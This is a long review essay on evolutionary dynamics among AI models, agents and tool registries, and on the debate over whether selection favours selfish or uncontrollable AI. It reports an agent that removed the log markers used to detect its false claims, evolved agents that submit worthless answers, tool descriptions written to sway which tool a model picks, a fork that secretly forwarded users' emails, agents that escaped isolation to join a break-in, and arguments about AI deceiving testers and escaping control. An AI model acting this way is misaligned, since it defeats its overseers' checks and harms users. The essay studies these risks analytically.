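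Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies of their parent. The rest had lethal mutations, because almost any error in a genome made of computer code stops it from working. He then added text that the program ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" in this text had changed to "evs.", and the offspring could still reproduce. All 20 of its offspring inherited the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

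Hintze tested whether selection could improve copying by starting a population of 100 with a deliberately poor copier. It produced 24 offspring, of which about 5.5% were exact copies, or about 1.3 on average. That is just above the one exact copy per parent that a lineage needs to persist, which is Eigen's condition in another form. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and every surviving model had inherited both. Selection had lowered the mutation rate because models that copied themselves accurately left more working offspring.

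In an earlier run, Hintze selected only for speed of reproduction. A mutant that barely trained its offspring reproduced extremely fast and filled 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Selection could also improve other abilities. One genome included rules for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. It also had a device that varied these rules more than it varied the rest of the genome. Hintze chose the best-scoring offspring that could still reproduce, and after 107 rounds the lineage played perfectly. Another lineage began with 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 rounds, it could answer only 84 of the 100 questions about them.

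Training every offspring from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Hintze also tested models that copied their weights with small random changes. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Twelve survived by acquiring a mutation that disabled the code for making mutations. A model with this change had offspring with no new lethal mutations, so its lineage took over but could no longer adapt. Drift and the resources needed for accurate copying keep mutation rates in organisms above zero, but a language model's rate can fall to zero because copying a file exactly is no harder than copying it with errors.

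These experiments show that a language model can meet the conditions for natural selection, but not how such a model could arise without design, since another language model wrote the first genomes under Hintze's direction. The tiny models also contained almost no information beyond their own genomes.

A useful language model contains far more information than its genome could hold, so it would have to pass on the rest by training its offspring. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model with 0.6 billion weights. A new model trained on its outputs soon learned to copy the genome almost exactly. But after about two days of training on a powerful graphics processor, the new model beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze estimates that training a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on a single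 consumer graphics card. He concludes that this method of reproduction is not yet technically or economically feasible for large models.

In his tests, the smallest model that could write a working genome had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the model he tried to copy. So a model small enough to reproduce by teaching could not yet write the genome it needed to do so.

### Selection, learning and search

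Hintze did not test the case in which a model copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on data that its lineage passes down with variation. He calls this Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits acquired during their lives. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to examine how fast such a process adapts.

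In their model, each individual chooses A or B. In every generation, A succeeds with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the result is the same for everyone. Individuals who made the successful choice leave m offspring, while the others leave none. If p is 0.6, an individual who always chooses A has the highest expected number of offspring, but a lineage of such individuals dies out the first time B succeeds. Lo and Zhao therefore measure success by a lineage's long-run growth instead of expected offspring. If a share f of the lineage chooses A, its size changes by a factor of mf when A succeeds and m(1 − f) when B does. The average logarithm of its growth is

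log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f equals p. A lineage with any other f falls short of this maximum by

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

R measures how badly adapted the lineage is. It is the *relative entropy* from information theory, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If conditions change so that p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but 40% of the lineage still chooses A, R is 0.081. The lineage grows about 8% more slowly per generation than it could.

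Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting to such a change. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and selection can only multiply individuals who already behave in the best way. In Lamarckian evolution, the other individuals also learn, closing a fixed fraction λ of the gap between their behaviour and the best in each generation, and they pass on what they have learned. In *agent-directed evolution*, an agent decides how many variants of its behaviour to try and generates them, an evaluator picks the best, and learning then improves it.

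In the main example, one individual in 10,000 has the best behaviour at the start, and learning closes 10% of the gap per generation. Reducing R to 1% of its initial value takes about 145 generations with Darwinian evolution, 22 with Lamarckian evolution, and 6.2 with agent-directed evolution, even if the agent tries only one variant per generation. If the agent tries ten, it takes 3.9 generations.

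Search always speeds up learning in this model, but learning beats selection in the long run only if it is effective enough. Selection eventually shrinks the badly adapted share of the population by an average factor of e^(−Δ) per generation, where Δ is the initial value of R. Learning shrinks the gap in behaviour by a factor of 1 − λ. Learning is therefore faster if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ).

Here that means closing more than 7.8% of the gap per generation.

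The ranking depends partly on how Lo and Zhao set up the comparison. Their Darwinian population has no mutations, so it could never adapt if no member had the best behaviour at the start. The agent's variants always move in the right direction, whereas most mutations in Hintze's genomes were lethal. The generation counts illustrate the model and don't predict how fast AI will develop.

In the same model, suppose the best share choosing A is 0.6 but the evaluator wrongly favours 0.5. The lineage approaches 0.5 just as fast as it would have approached the right target, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Its R falls from 0.081 to 0.020 and then stops falling, even though the lineage keeps improving by the evaluator's measure. With a target of 0.3, R would rise to 0.19, and trying more variants would make the lineage worse off sooner.

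Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code and keep changes that score well. The evaluation used markers in the agents' logs to detect when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct such a mistake if some individuals already have the right behaviour, because their lineage grows faster. But if one individual in 10,000 has it and the rest have settled at 0.5, the better lineage needs about 450 generations to reach half the population. The partial improvement from 0.4 to 0.5 makes the rest harder to displace. If they had stayed at 0.4, the better lineage would need only about 115 generations.

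## Language-model agents in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) bred system prompts in populations of 20 AI agents that gained or lost money by doing arithmetic. All the agents ran on the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and submitted an answer.

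Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the token market, it paid no fine for wrong answers but paid one unit for every *token* (a word or part of one) it produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. The experimenters' program then picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". A new agent started with the rewritten prompt.

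These populations had variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. The variation was blind because Claude received only the prompt it was rewriting, not the payment rule. The agents also had no access to the rule, no memory of earlier rounds and no feedback on whether their answers were right.

### Two markets and a control

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran ten control populations without money. In these, two random agents left after each round, and random members of the population supplied the prompts for their replacements. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

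| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even if it gets 80% of its answers right. At 37% it loses an average of 215 units a round, and three wrong answers in a row bankrupt a new agent. By the last round the average agent was making money. Over the whole run, only 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round, or about 19 replacements in total in a population of 20, which left little time for cumulative selection. Much of the improvement probably came from removing founders with poor prompts and copying the better ones.

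The token market was harsher. An agent there broke even at 100 tokens, so the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end, and about two went bankrupt per round. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Rapid turnover alone doesn't explain this, because the control populations lost agents just as fast and kept nearly seven founding lineages.

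The inherited prompts are in ordinary English, so anyone can read what evolved. In the accuracy market, late prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. In the token market, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

### Why accuracy fell when errors were free

Accuracy fell by almost three quarters, although the token market neither rewarded nor punished it. Claude is much better at multiplying large numbers when it writes out the steps. The experimenters had switched off its separate reasoning mode, so the agent paid for every token of its working. Prompts that discouraged writing saved money but also removed the working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was nearly as strong in the control populations, so it came from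 the model and not from selection.

Biologists call such characteristics *correlated traits*. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, quote Darwin's warning that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts unintentionally, because of "the mysterious laws of correlation". In 1979 Russell Lande published an equation for this effect, which Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) discuss. For two traits, token use T and accuracy A, it becomes

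ΔT = Vₜβₜ + Cβₐ

ΔA = Cβₜ + Vₐβₐ.

Here ΔT and ΔA are the changes in the population's averages, Vₜ and Vₐ are the heritable variances of the two traits, and C is their heritable covariance. Each β is a selection gradient, which is a trait's own effect on fitness. In the token market βₐ is zero, because a correct answer earns no more than a wrong one of the same length, so ΔA = Cβₜ. Since C is positive and βₜ is negative, accuracy falls.

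*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) explains how to separate such indirect effects from direct selection on a trait. In the token market, the surviving agents made more mistakes than the bankrupt ones, so someone who compared only these two groups might conclude that the market favoured mistakes. Comparing agents that used the same number of tokens would correct this.

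Something similar can happen when developers train a model's weights. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each question came with another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The Price equation, with the model's possible answers as the population, closely matched the change. But this is a less clear case of a correlated trait than the token market. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so following suggestions that are right half the time doubles the reward. The training therefore directly favoured following suggestions, even though the reward rule didn't include it.

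Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of problem, arithmetic, which they chose because they expected this correlation. They also adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. The experiment therefore can't show how often saving tokens makes agents worse at other work. For example, an agent with a calculator could be both brief and correct, so charging it for tokens might do no harm.

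### What the control populations measure

Claude might also tend to change prompts in a particular direction when it rewrites them, which would be a *transmission bias*. The control populations measure this bias because the selection term of the Price equation averages zero in them. Their accuracy rose by 29 percentage points and their token use by 73. Neither rise was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.117 and p = 0.129). But ten runs could easily miss a real bias, and both rises are what one would expect if Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate.

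A fair test of selection therefore compares each market's last round with the control's. The accuracy market ended with significantly higher accuracy than the control, at 94% against 67%. Its token use was also higher, at 443 against 383, but that difference could be due to chance, so the experiment is not good evidence that selection caused the rise. In the token market, both accuracy and token use ended far below the control's, so selection overcame any bias toward longer prompts.

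The control probably overstates the bias in the accuracy market. It replaced two agents per round instead of 0.74, which gave Claude nearly three times as many chances to rewrite prompts.

### Whether the agents had goals

The populations in the token market adapted to the payment rules only because some prompts lasted longer and left more copies. The resulting agents look like workers who take the money and hand in worthless answers. Pilgrim and colleagues say that this resembles selfish behaviour, but no agent was acting in its own interest. The agents could not have pursued profit, because they did not know they could make any.

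Dickinson's test, in which a rat's reward becomes unattractive, has an equivalent here. If the experimenters moved an agent from the token market to the accuracy market, it would get the same prompt and the same kind of problem, with no sign that anything had changed. It would therefore keep answering without any working until the fines bankrupted it. Its brevity is thus only a habit with respect to profit, and this result follows from the design, so nobody needs to run the test.

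The agents may still have had other goals. An agent that checks its multiplication can find and correct a slip, which is the kind of persistence Nagel had in mind. Agents that submit their first guess without written working can't show this persistence, because they have nothing to correct. Experimenters could test for it by changing a digit in an agent's working and seeing whether the agent still reached the right answer, but Pilgrim and colleagues report no such test. Some prompts also state an aim, for example that accuracy matters more than speed. This is much closer than anything in *E. coli* to Okasha's idea of an inner state that represents a goal.

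If the accurate agents did pursue correct answers, selection was only part of the cause. Anthropic had already trained the model to follow instructions and solve problems, and the market changed only its instructions.

### Selection by benchmark score

Pilgrim and colleagues' program ranked agents by profit and bred from the top five, which weakens the contrast they draw between their market and systems in which a designer specifies a fitness function. They acknowledge that the design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. Other researchers have selected among agents using an openly stated score.

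*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known of these systems. It started with a single coding agent, whose descendants edited their own scaffolds while the underlying model stayed the same. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

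The system was more likely to choose agents as parents if they had high scores or few offspring, and it kept every agent that could still edit code. This allowed it to cross valleys in the fitness landscape. The lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice included a version that scored lower than its parent. The system did worse when the researchers made it always build on the latest working version.

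In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent examines records of its own test performance and proposes an improvement. Variation is therefore not blind, because the parent, unlike the agents in the market, has evidence of what selection favours. People still fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of whole clades to guide evolution.

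In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) evolved the scaffold of an agent made by the software company Salesforce, again without changing the model. A new version could become a parent only if it improved on its own parent overall and lost no more than a set amount on tasks the parent could already solve. The agent's score rose from 75.5% to 83.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and from 43.5% to 93.0% on WebArena-Infinity, a set of tasks in web applications. On the web tasks, the number of attempts that broke the rules also fell, from 293 to 17 out of 1,260. A trait that changes along with the score can therefore improve, although separate safeguards may have contributed to this fall.

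The researchers say they mean "natural selection" literally, because nobody supplied correct answers or picked the winners by hand. But people chose the benchmarks, an AI judge helped decide which versions to keep, and the system aimed its edits at tasks the agent was failing. This is closer to automated breeding. As in breeding, the measured score could improve more than the ability it was meant to measure. On TerminalWorld, a third benchmark, the agent's score on the training tasks used for selection rose from about 50% to 100%, but on 41 new tasks it solved 28, up from 25. With so few tasks, that gain could easily be due to chance.

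### Users who copy each other

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population for which no designer sets a target. The population consists of 512 imaginary users, each with an AI assistant. Each user chooses one of three language models and tells it to favour either the group ("Collective") or the user ("Selfish"). The models wrote strategies for three games in advance, as computer code. After playing, each user compares results with one other user and may copy that user's choice of model and attitude. A user who copies gets a newly drawn strategy, and so inherits only the model and attitude.

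Copying is more likely when the other user did better, but chance plays a large part. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the other user's payoff minus one's own. Even at the greatest possible difference, a user copies a more successful one only 73% of the time and a less successful one 27% of the time. The table shows where the populations ended up after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the users' total payoff, on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

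| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group. A contributor therefore gets back half of their own unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half the users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only Collective users, and these users will tend to do well and attract imitators. A group of 64 has practically no chance of being all Collective. In large groups, selection therefore favours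 the Selfish approach even though it makes nearly everyone worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Unlike the agents in the market, these users know their payoffs and deliberately copy success, but none of them aims for the collapse in welfare. When imitation depended more strongly on payoffs, the share of Collective users usually fell further, and large groups remained riskier. Willis and colleagues present this as a warning rather than a forecast, since real users also have habits, brand loyalties and switching costs.

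## An open ecosystem of AI tools: which conditions it meets

AI agents often rely on tools that other people wrote, such as a program that searches for flights or sends email. They can also load *skills*, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with code, for particular kinds of task. Developers publish tools and skills in public registries, such as the one for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to tools. That registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and holds descriptions of tools and links to code stored elsewhere. Anyone can add a tool to a registry, and some tools get far more use than others without anybody having planned it, whereas in the simulated market a program picked the parents of each new agent.

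### Variation and heredity

A registry has plenty of variation. Several developers may publish tools for the same job, and each can release new versions. Most of the changes are deliberate rather than blind.

Heredity is less straightforward. A developer can *fork* a tool, which means making an exact copy of its code and then developing the copy separately. But many tools only pass requests to a company's online service. A fork of such a tool includes the description and the connecting code but not the service, its data or the company's reputation. A skill that consists only of instructions, by contrast, can be copied in full.

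Other tools have no single parent, because their developers wrote them from scratch or borrowed from several competitors. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich count this kind of borrowing as horizontal transmission, in which traits pass between members of the same generation. They think natural selection becomes less effective when lineages mix this much. But they also note that bacteria often exchange genes and still evolve very well by natural selection, so borrowing weakens heredity in a registry without removing it.

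A tool can inherit what made another tool attractive and then change for the worse. In a 2025 case, the company Koi Security reported that someone had copied the code of a legitimate email tool and published it under the same name. Fifteen versions worked normally, and the next one secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address.

### Success and the words in a description

A language model usually chooses among its available tools by reading their names and descriptions. In 2025, Kazem Faghih and colleagues edited descriptions without changing what the tools did. Some edits, such as adding an assertive claim that the tool was the best for the purpose, had a large effect. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, used tools with suitably edited descriptions more than ten times as much as the same tools with their original descriptions.

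Suppose that one tool succeeds 90% of the time and a rival succeeds 60% of the time, and that a model at first chooses them equally often. It completes 75 of every 100 tasks. The worse tool's developer then edits its description so that the model calls it ten times as often as the better one, or about 91 times in every 100. The model now completes only about 63 tasks, 55 with the worse tool and eight with the better one. The better tool would rank first only if tools were ranked by success rate, because the worse one now has more successes as well as more calls.

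The description is still one of the tool's own features, and a fork copies it. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, success that comes from the description depends on an intrinsic feature, so selection could build on it, producing better descriptions without necessarily improving the tools.

Other causes of success are extrinsic. Thierry Blankenstein and colleagues found in 2025 that some models tend to choose whichever tool comes earlier in the list. A tool may also succeed because a popular application includes it by default. Forks of a tool don't inherit its place in the list or its default status.

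### Use is not reproduction

A tool that agents use a million times is still one entry in the registry. Each use may start a temporary copy of the program, but these copies are identical and disappear when their tasks end. Heavy use can keep a tool in the registry by giving its developer a reason to maintain it while other developers abandon theirs. This is differential persistence, which sorts tools without copying them. As the 20-feature calculation showed, sorting without copying can find good candidates but can't refine them much.

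Suppose ten of the 1,000 tools in a registry have a persuasive sentence in their descriptions that brings in ten times as much use. If the operators delete the 900 least used tools, the share with the sentence rises from 1% to 10%, but there are still only ten of them. If developers instead make new forks in proportion to use, and the forks replace the old tools, the odds that a tool has the sentence multiply by ten in each round. The share goes from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. About 910 tools then have the sentence, and a further improvement could arise in any of them.

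Real registries fall between these cases. Developers fork popular tools, but they also fork tools they happen to know or whose licences are convenient, so the link between use and copying is weak. It would be strong if a program regularly made altered copies of the most used tools, published them, and repeated this with the results. The registry would then have cumulative selection without needing a person in each round. Agents that could publish modified versions of the tools they used would have much the same effect.

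For now, people make most of the decisions. They write, publish and install the tools, give agents permission to use them, and remove malicious ones. The main exception is the models' choice of which tools to use. Nobody decided that models should pick tools with assertive descriptions more often, and a developer who keeps whichever wording gets the most use may not know why it works.

### Hendrycks's argument that selection will favour selfish AI

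The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI in general already meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there are many varied AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones.

Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, such as when the beneficiaries are relatives or can return the favour. He doubts that humans could rely on either circumstance with AIs much more capable than themselves. He argues that competition will lead companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and give them more and more control. He expects these agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, and to have weak moral constraints.

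Unlike many arguments about AI risk, this one doesn't depend on a single system that pursues one objective to the extreme. Hendrycks compares advanced AIs to an invasive species and points out that taking an objective to the extreme can reduce fitness. The argument also doesn't require the AIs to want anything. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* gives the example of an AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job, and calls this selfish behaviour without intent. This use of "selfish" is very broad, since it would also cover a tractor that replaces a farm worker.

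Lewontin's conditions imply that some traits will become more common, but not which ones. A registry of AI tools meets the conditions, at least loosely, and the traits that spread there depend on whether persuasive wording, reliability or a low price leads to more use. To conclude that selfishness will spread, Hendrycks also has to show that selfish AIs would be copied more than cooperative ones in the markets where people choose AIs.

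### Dogs, aircraft and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have often selected for obedience and low aggression. A dog that bites people may never get to breed. They accuse Hendrycks of starting with a definition of natural selection that includes breeding and then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

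They use *domestication* to mean that people control reproduction. Current AI is domesticated in this sense, because people decide which systems to build, release and replace. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving modified copies. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes the similar point that when future systems design their own successors, people will decide, at least at first, which lineages get computing resources.

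A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred dogs for fighting. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want, and that most customers and regulators don't want AI that seeks dominance.

Competition might still push companies to sell systems that nobody would choose if everyone could agree on a standard. Boudry and Friederich reply that commercial aircraft became much safer in a competitive market, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it, and accidents could ruin an airline. They give nuclear power as another example. They also recognize that AI is different because it has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and because its developers don't fully understand how it works. They compare this lack of understanding to breeding before genetics,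 when people selected plants and animals without knowing how inheritance worked.

The aircraft example works best where customers can see the trait that matters. A crash is hard to hide, but a user may never learn that an agent chose a worse tool because of its description. Selection can also be deliberate about one trait and blind about another, although blind and deliberate selection are the main alternatives in the argument. For example, a developer who deliberately selects for popular tools may unknowingly favor those with exaggerated descriptions.

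Domestication can itself cause problems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI has no evolved drive for dominance, because people select it for usefulness. But the paper argues that this selection makes AI sycophantic, so that it confirms people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions.

### Harm without selfishness

If so, selfishness may be the wrong thing to look for. Ramsey and Tao make that claim in the title of their 2026 paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, though Pilgrim and colleagues list them among those who warn that AI could evolve in uncontrolled ways.

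The fall in accuracy in the token market is an example of harm without selfishness. Testing the agents only for selfish motives would have missed the problem, but a simple arithmetic test would have found it. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that other correlations between traits may be harder to anticipate than the one between accuracy and token use.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on what they call evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, describes two scenarios. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem scenario*, selection comes from an open environment and people lose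 control.

Their examples of ecosystem scenarios include Tierra, a program from the early 1990s in which small pieces of code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Without anyone setting a target, parasites evolved that used other programs' copying code, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. Tierra had the features of an ecosystem that matter for selection, even though it ran inside a closed virtual computer.

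Müller and his co-authors think AI research is moving toward ecosystem scenarios, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents edit their own scaffolds. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disagrees because people chose the coding tests that largely decided which agents could have descendants. He is right that people set the criteria, but this did not guarantee the result they wanted, since one agent removed the evaluation's markers.

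A tool registry has features of both the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. People control which tools are published and removed, as in the breeder scenario, but how much each tool is used depends on the choices of many people and models, as in an ecosystem. Müller and his co-authors make a similar point about openly available models, which are cheap to copy and modify. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which models succeed, and they say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

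Boudry answers the claim that domestication requires centralized control by pointing out that thousands of farmers and dog owners produced crop varieties and dog breeds with no central plan. He adds that different breeders want different things, which makes it less likely that every lineage will evolve toward the same selfish type. His reply works less well for tools if most agents run on a few models with the same preferences, because the same phrases would then be selected everywhere.

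### Selecting for intelligence

The main objection to the domestication analogy is that people select AI systems for different traits than they selected in animals. Farmers chose animals for things like milk and meat, which had little effect on whether people could control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and greater ability may make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of its researchers' work, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

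Boudry responds with the example of chess programs, which developers have selected for ability for decades. The programs are now far better than any human player but no harder to control. In his view, a drive for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are a convenient example for him because they only choose moves on a board. An agent that writes software and uses online services has many more ways to get around a restriction, whether or not it has any drive for dominance. But Müller and his co-authors also have to show that the more capable variants escape control more often, and that escaping gives them more descendants.

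They also warn that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will select for the ability to get around the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This is true if some variants are harder to remove than others, but imperfect control can still work. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching every person on Earth. If each copy of a program makes five more and defenders remove 85% of them, each copy leaves 0.75 survivors on average, and the lineage dies out. A variant that defenders remove only 70% of the time leaves 1.5 and spreads. The outcome depends on whether such a variant appears before the lineage is gone.

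Boudry expects something in between, like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He accepts that feral AI would probably be very hard to stamp out, and he thinks it is likely to arise eventually, by accident or malice. But he doesn't think it would end the world, because parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. The comparison is only moderately reassuring, since a parasite usually depends on its host, but a program could depend on computers and might not depend on people in the same way.

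### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry also published a short version of his criticism in the *Proceedings*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in July (*Reply to Boudry*, 2026). They wrote that regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because the possible harm includes the collapse of human society. They also defended their warning about breeding, arguing that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

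Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of going without a technology. His examples include opposition to nuclear power, which he says led to many deaths from air pollution because fossil fuels were used instead. He grants that the principle has more force when a harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. On testing, he says that breeders judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding their genes. This comparison is a weak answer to the worry about rare failures, because one badly bred dog can do only limited damage, while a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy.

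They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that a deceptive AI can gain leverage over people, whether its deception evolved or came from training, and that this could help it acquire the ability to replicate. Boudry answers that deception in biology benefits the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing markings knows nothing about them, but its genes spread because the markings work. He says a language model does not benefit in this way, because nothing about its future copies depends on whether it deceives anyone.

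This is too strong if developers use tests to decide which models to release and build on. A model that misleads its testers could then have more successors than one that fails openly. Boudry and Friederich's better reply is that such a process would have to continue over many generations, with deception increasing each time and developers never managing to select against it. Boudry says companies have so far responded to deceptive behaviour by training against it. Only testing can show whether that removes the deception or makes it harder to detect.

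Both sides think that blind selection among AIs would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. They disagree mostly about how close AI is to such selection.

### Copying and break-ins without evolution

Müller and colleagues cite reports that current AI systems have copied themselves, sometimes without authorization, but accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Copying is only part of what evolution requires. The selection part of the Price equation is zero if a model makes a hundred exact copies of itself, because there is no variation, or if the copies differ only in ways that don't affect how many further copies they leave. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers could not evolve to succeed humans unless they replicated without human help and kept getting better at it.

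An agent's unauthorized act is even further from evolution. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents, each working on a cybersecurity task in what should have been isolation, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. The incident was serious, but it gives no evidence that the agents who joined left more descendants than those who didn't. Brennan and colleagues note that the observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. Selection would be involved if later systems inherited the behaviour because it had helped earlier ones succeed, for example through a training process that rewarded it.

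A domesticated lineage also has to survive on its own before it can evolve in the wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that have gone feral, reports that domestication can reduce an organism's ability to thrive in nature, but that many domesticated organisms have thrived there anyway. AI systems need hardware, electricity and usually somebody's paid account, so they now depend on people at least as much as most livestock does.

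### Measuring evolvability

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until it is measurable. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" covering five properties. It would apply to the whole system around a model, because prompts, memories and tools can evolve even if the model doesn't. The entries below for a registry are rough judgements.

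| Property | A registry where people publish the tools |
|---|---|
| Making new copies or instances without people | Mostly absent; agents start temporary runs, but people publish new tools |
| Prompts, memories, tools or code that persist and pass on | Present in versions and forks |
| Ways of producing variation | Present, mostly directed by people |
| Selection pressures | Present through installation, use and removal |
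| Access to browsers, cloud services and other systems | Present for many agents, within permissions that people grant |

The registry already has most of these properties, as does a lot of ordinary software. The assessment depends on whether they form a loop, in which success leads to altered copies that then compete. The main reason a registry doesn't form this loop is that it lacks the first property, so the assessment should focus mostly on any change that lets agents publish tools by themselves.

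Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Before release, developers would have to meet limits such as no unsupervised self-deployment or autonomous acquisition of cloud resources. Each variant would carry a digital signature and be revocable, and shutdown tests would check that people could still stop the system in unfamiliar conditions. A registry could use the signatures and lineage records to trace all the forks of a harmful tool.

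These rules are useful, but most of them prohibit things without setting thresholds. Rana and Singh don't say how much variation or how strong a selection pressure should trigger them. Lineage records could help set thresholds by showing whether heavily used tools leave more forks and whether those forks keep the features that made the original tools popular.

### When users' rewards do the selecting

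Brennan and colleagues study what evolves if people select agents by rewarding them. In their model, when an agent's task conflicts with a rule of conduct, the agent can either complete the task or follow the rule. As in Lo and Zhao's model, the environment rewards one action in each generation, and only copies that took that action reproduce.

If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and conduct 20% of the time, the lineage again grows fastest when its copies match these frequencies. But a copy that follows this mixture does what the environment rewards only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while one that always completed the task would do so 80% of the time. So selection favours behaviour that would please users less often than always completing the task, even though users give the rewards.

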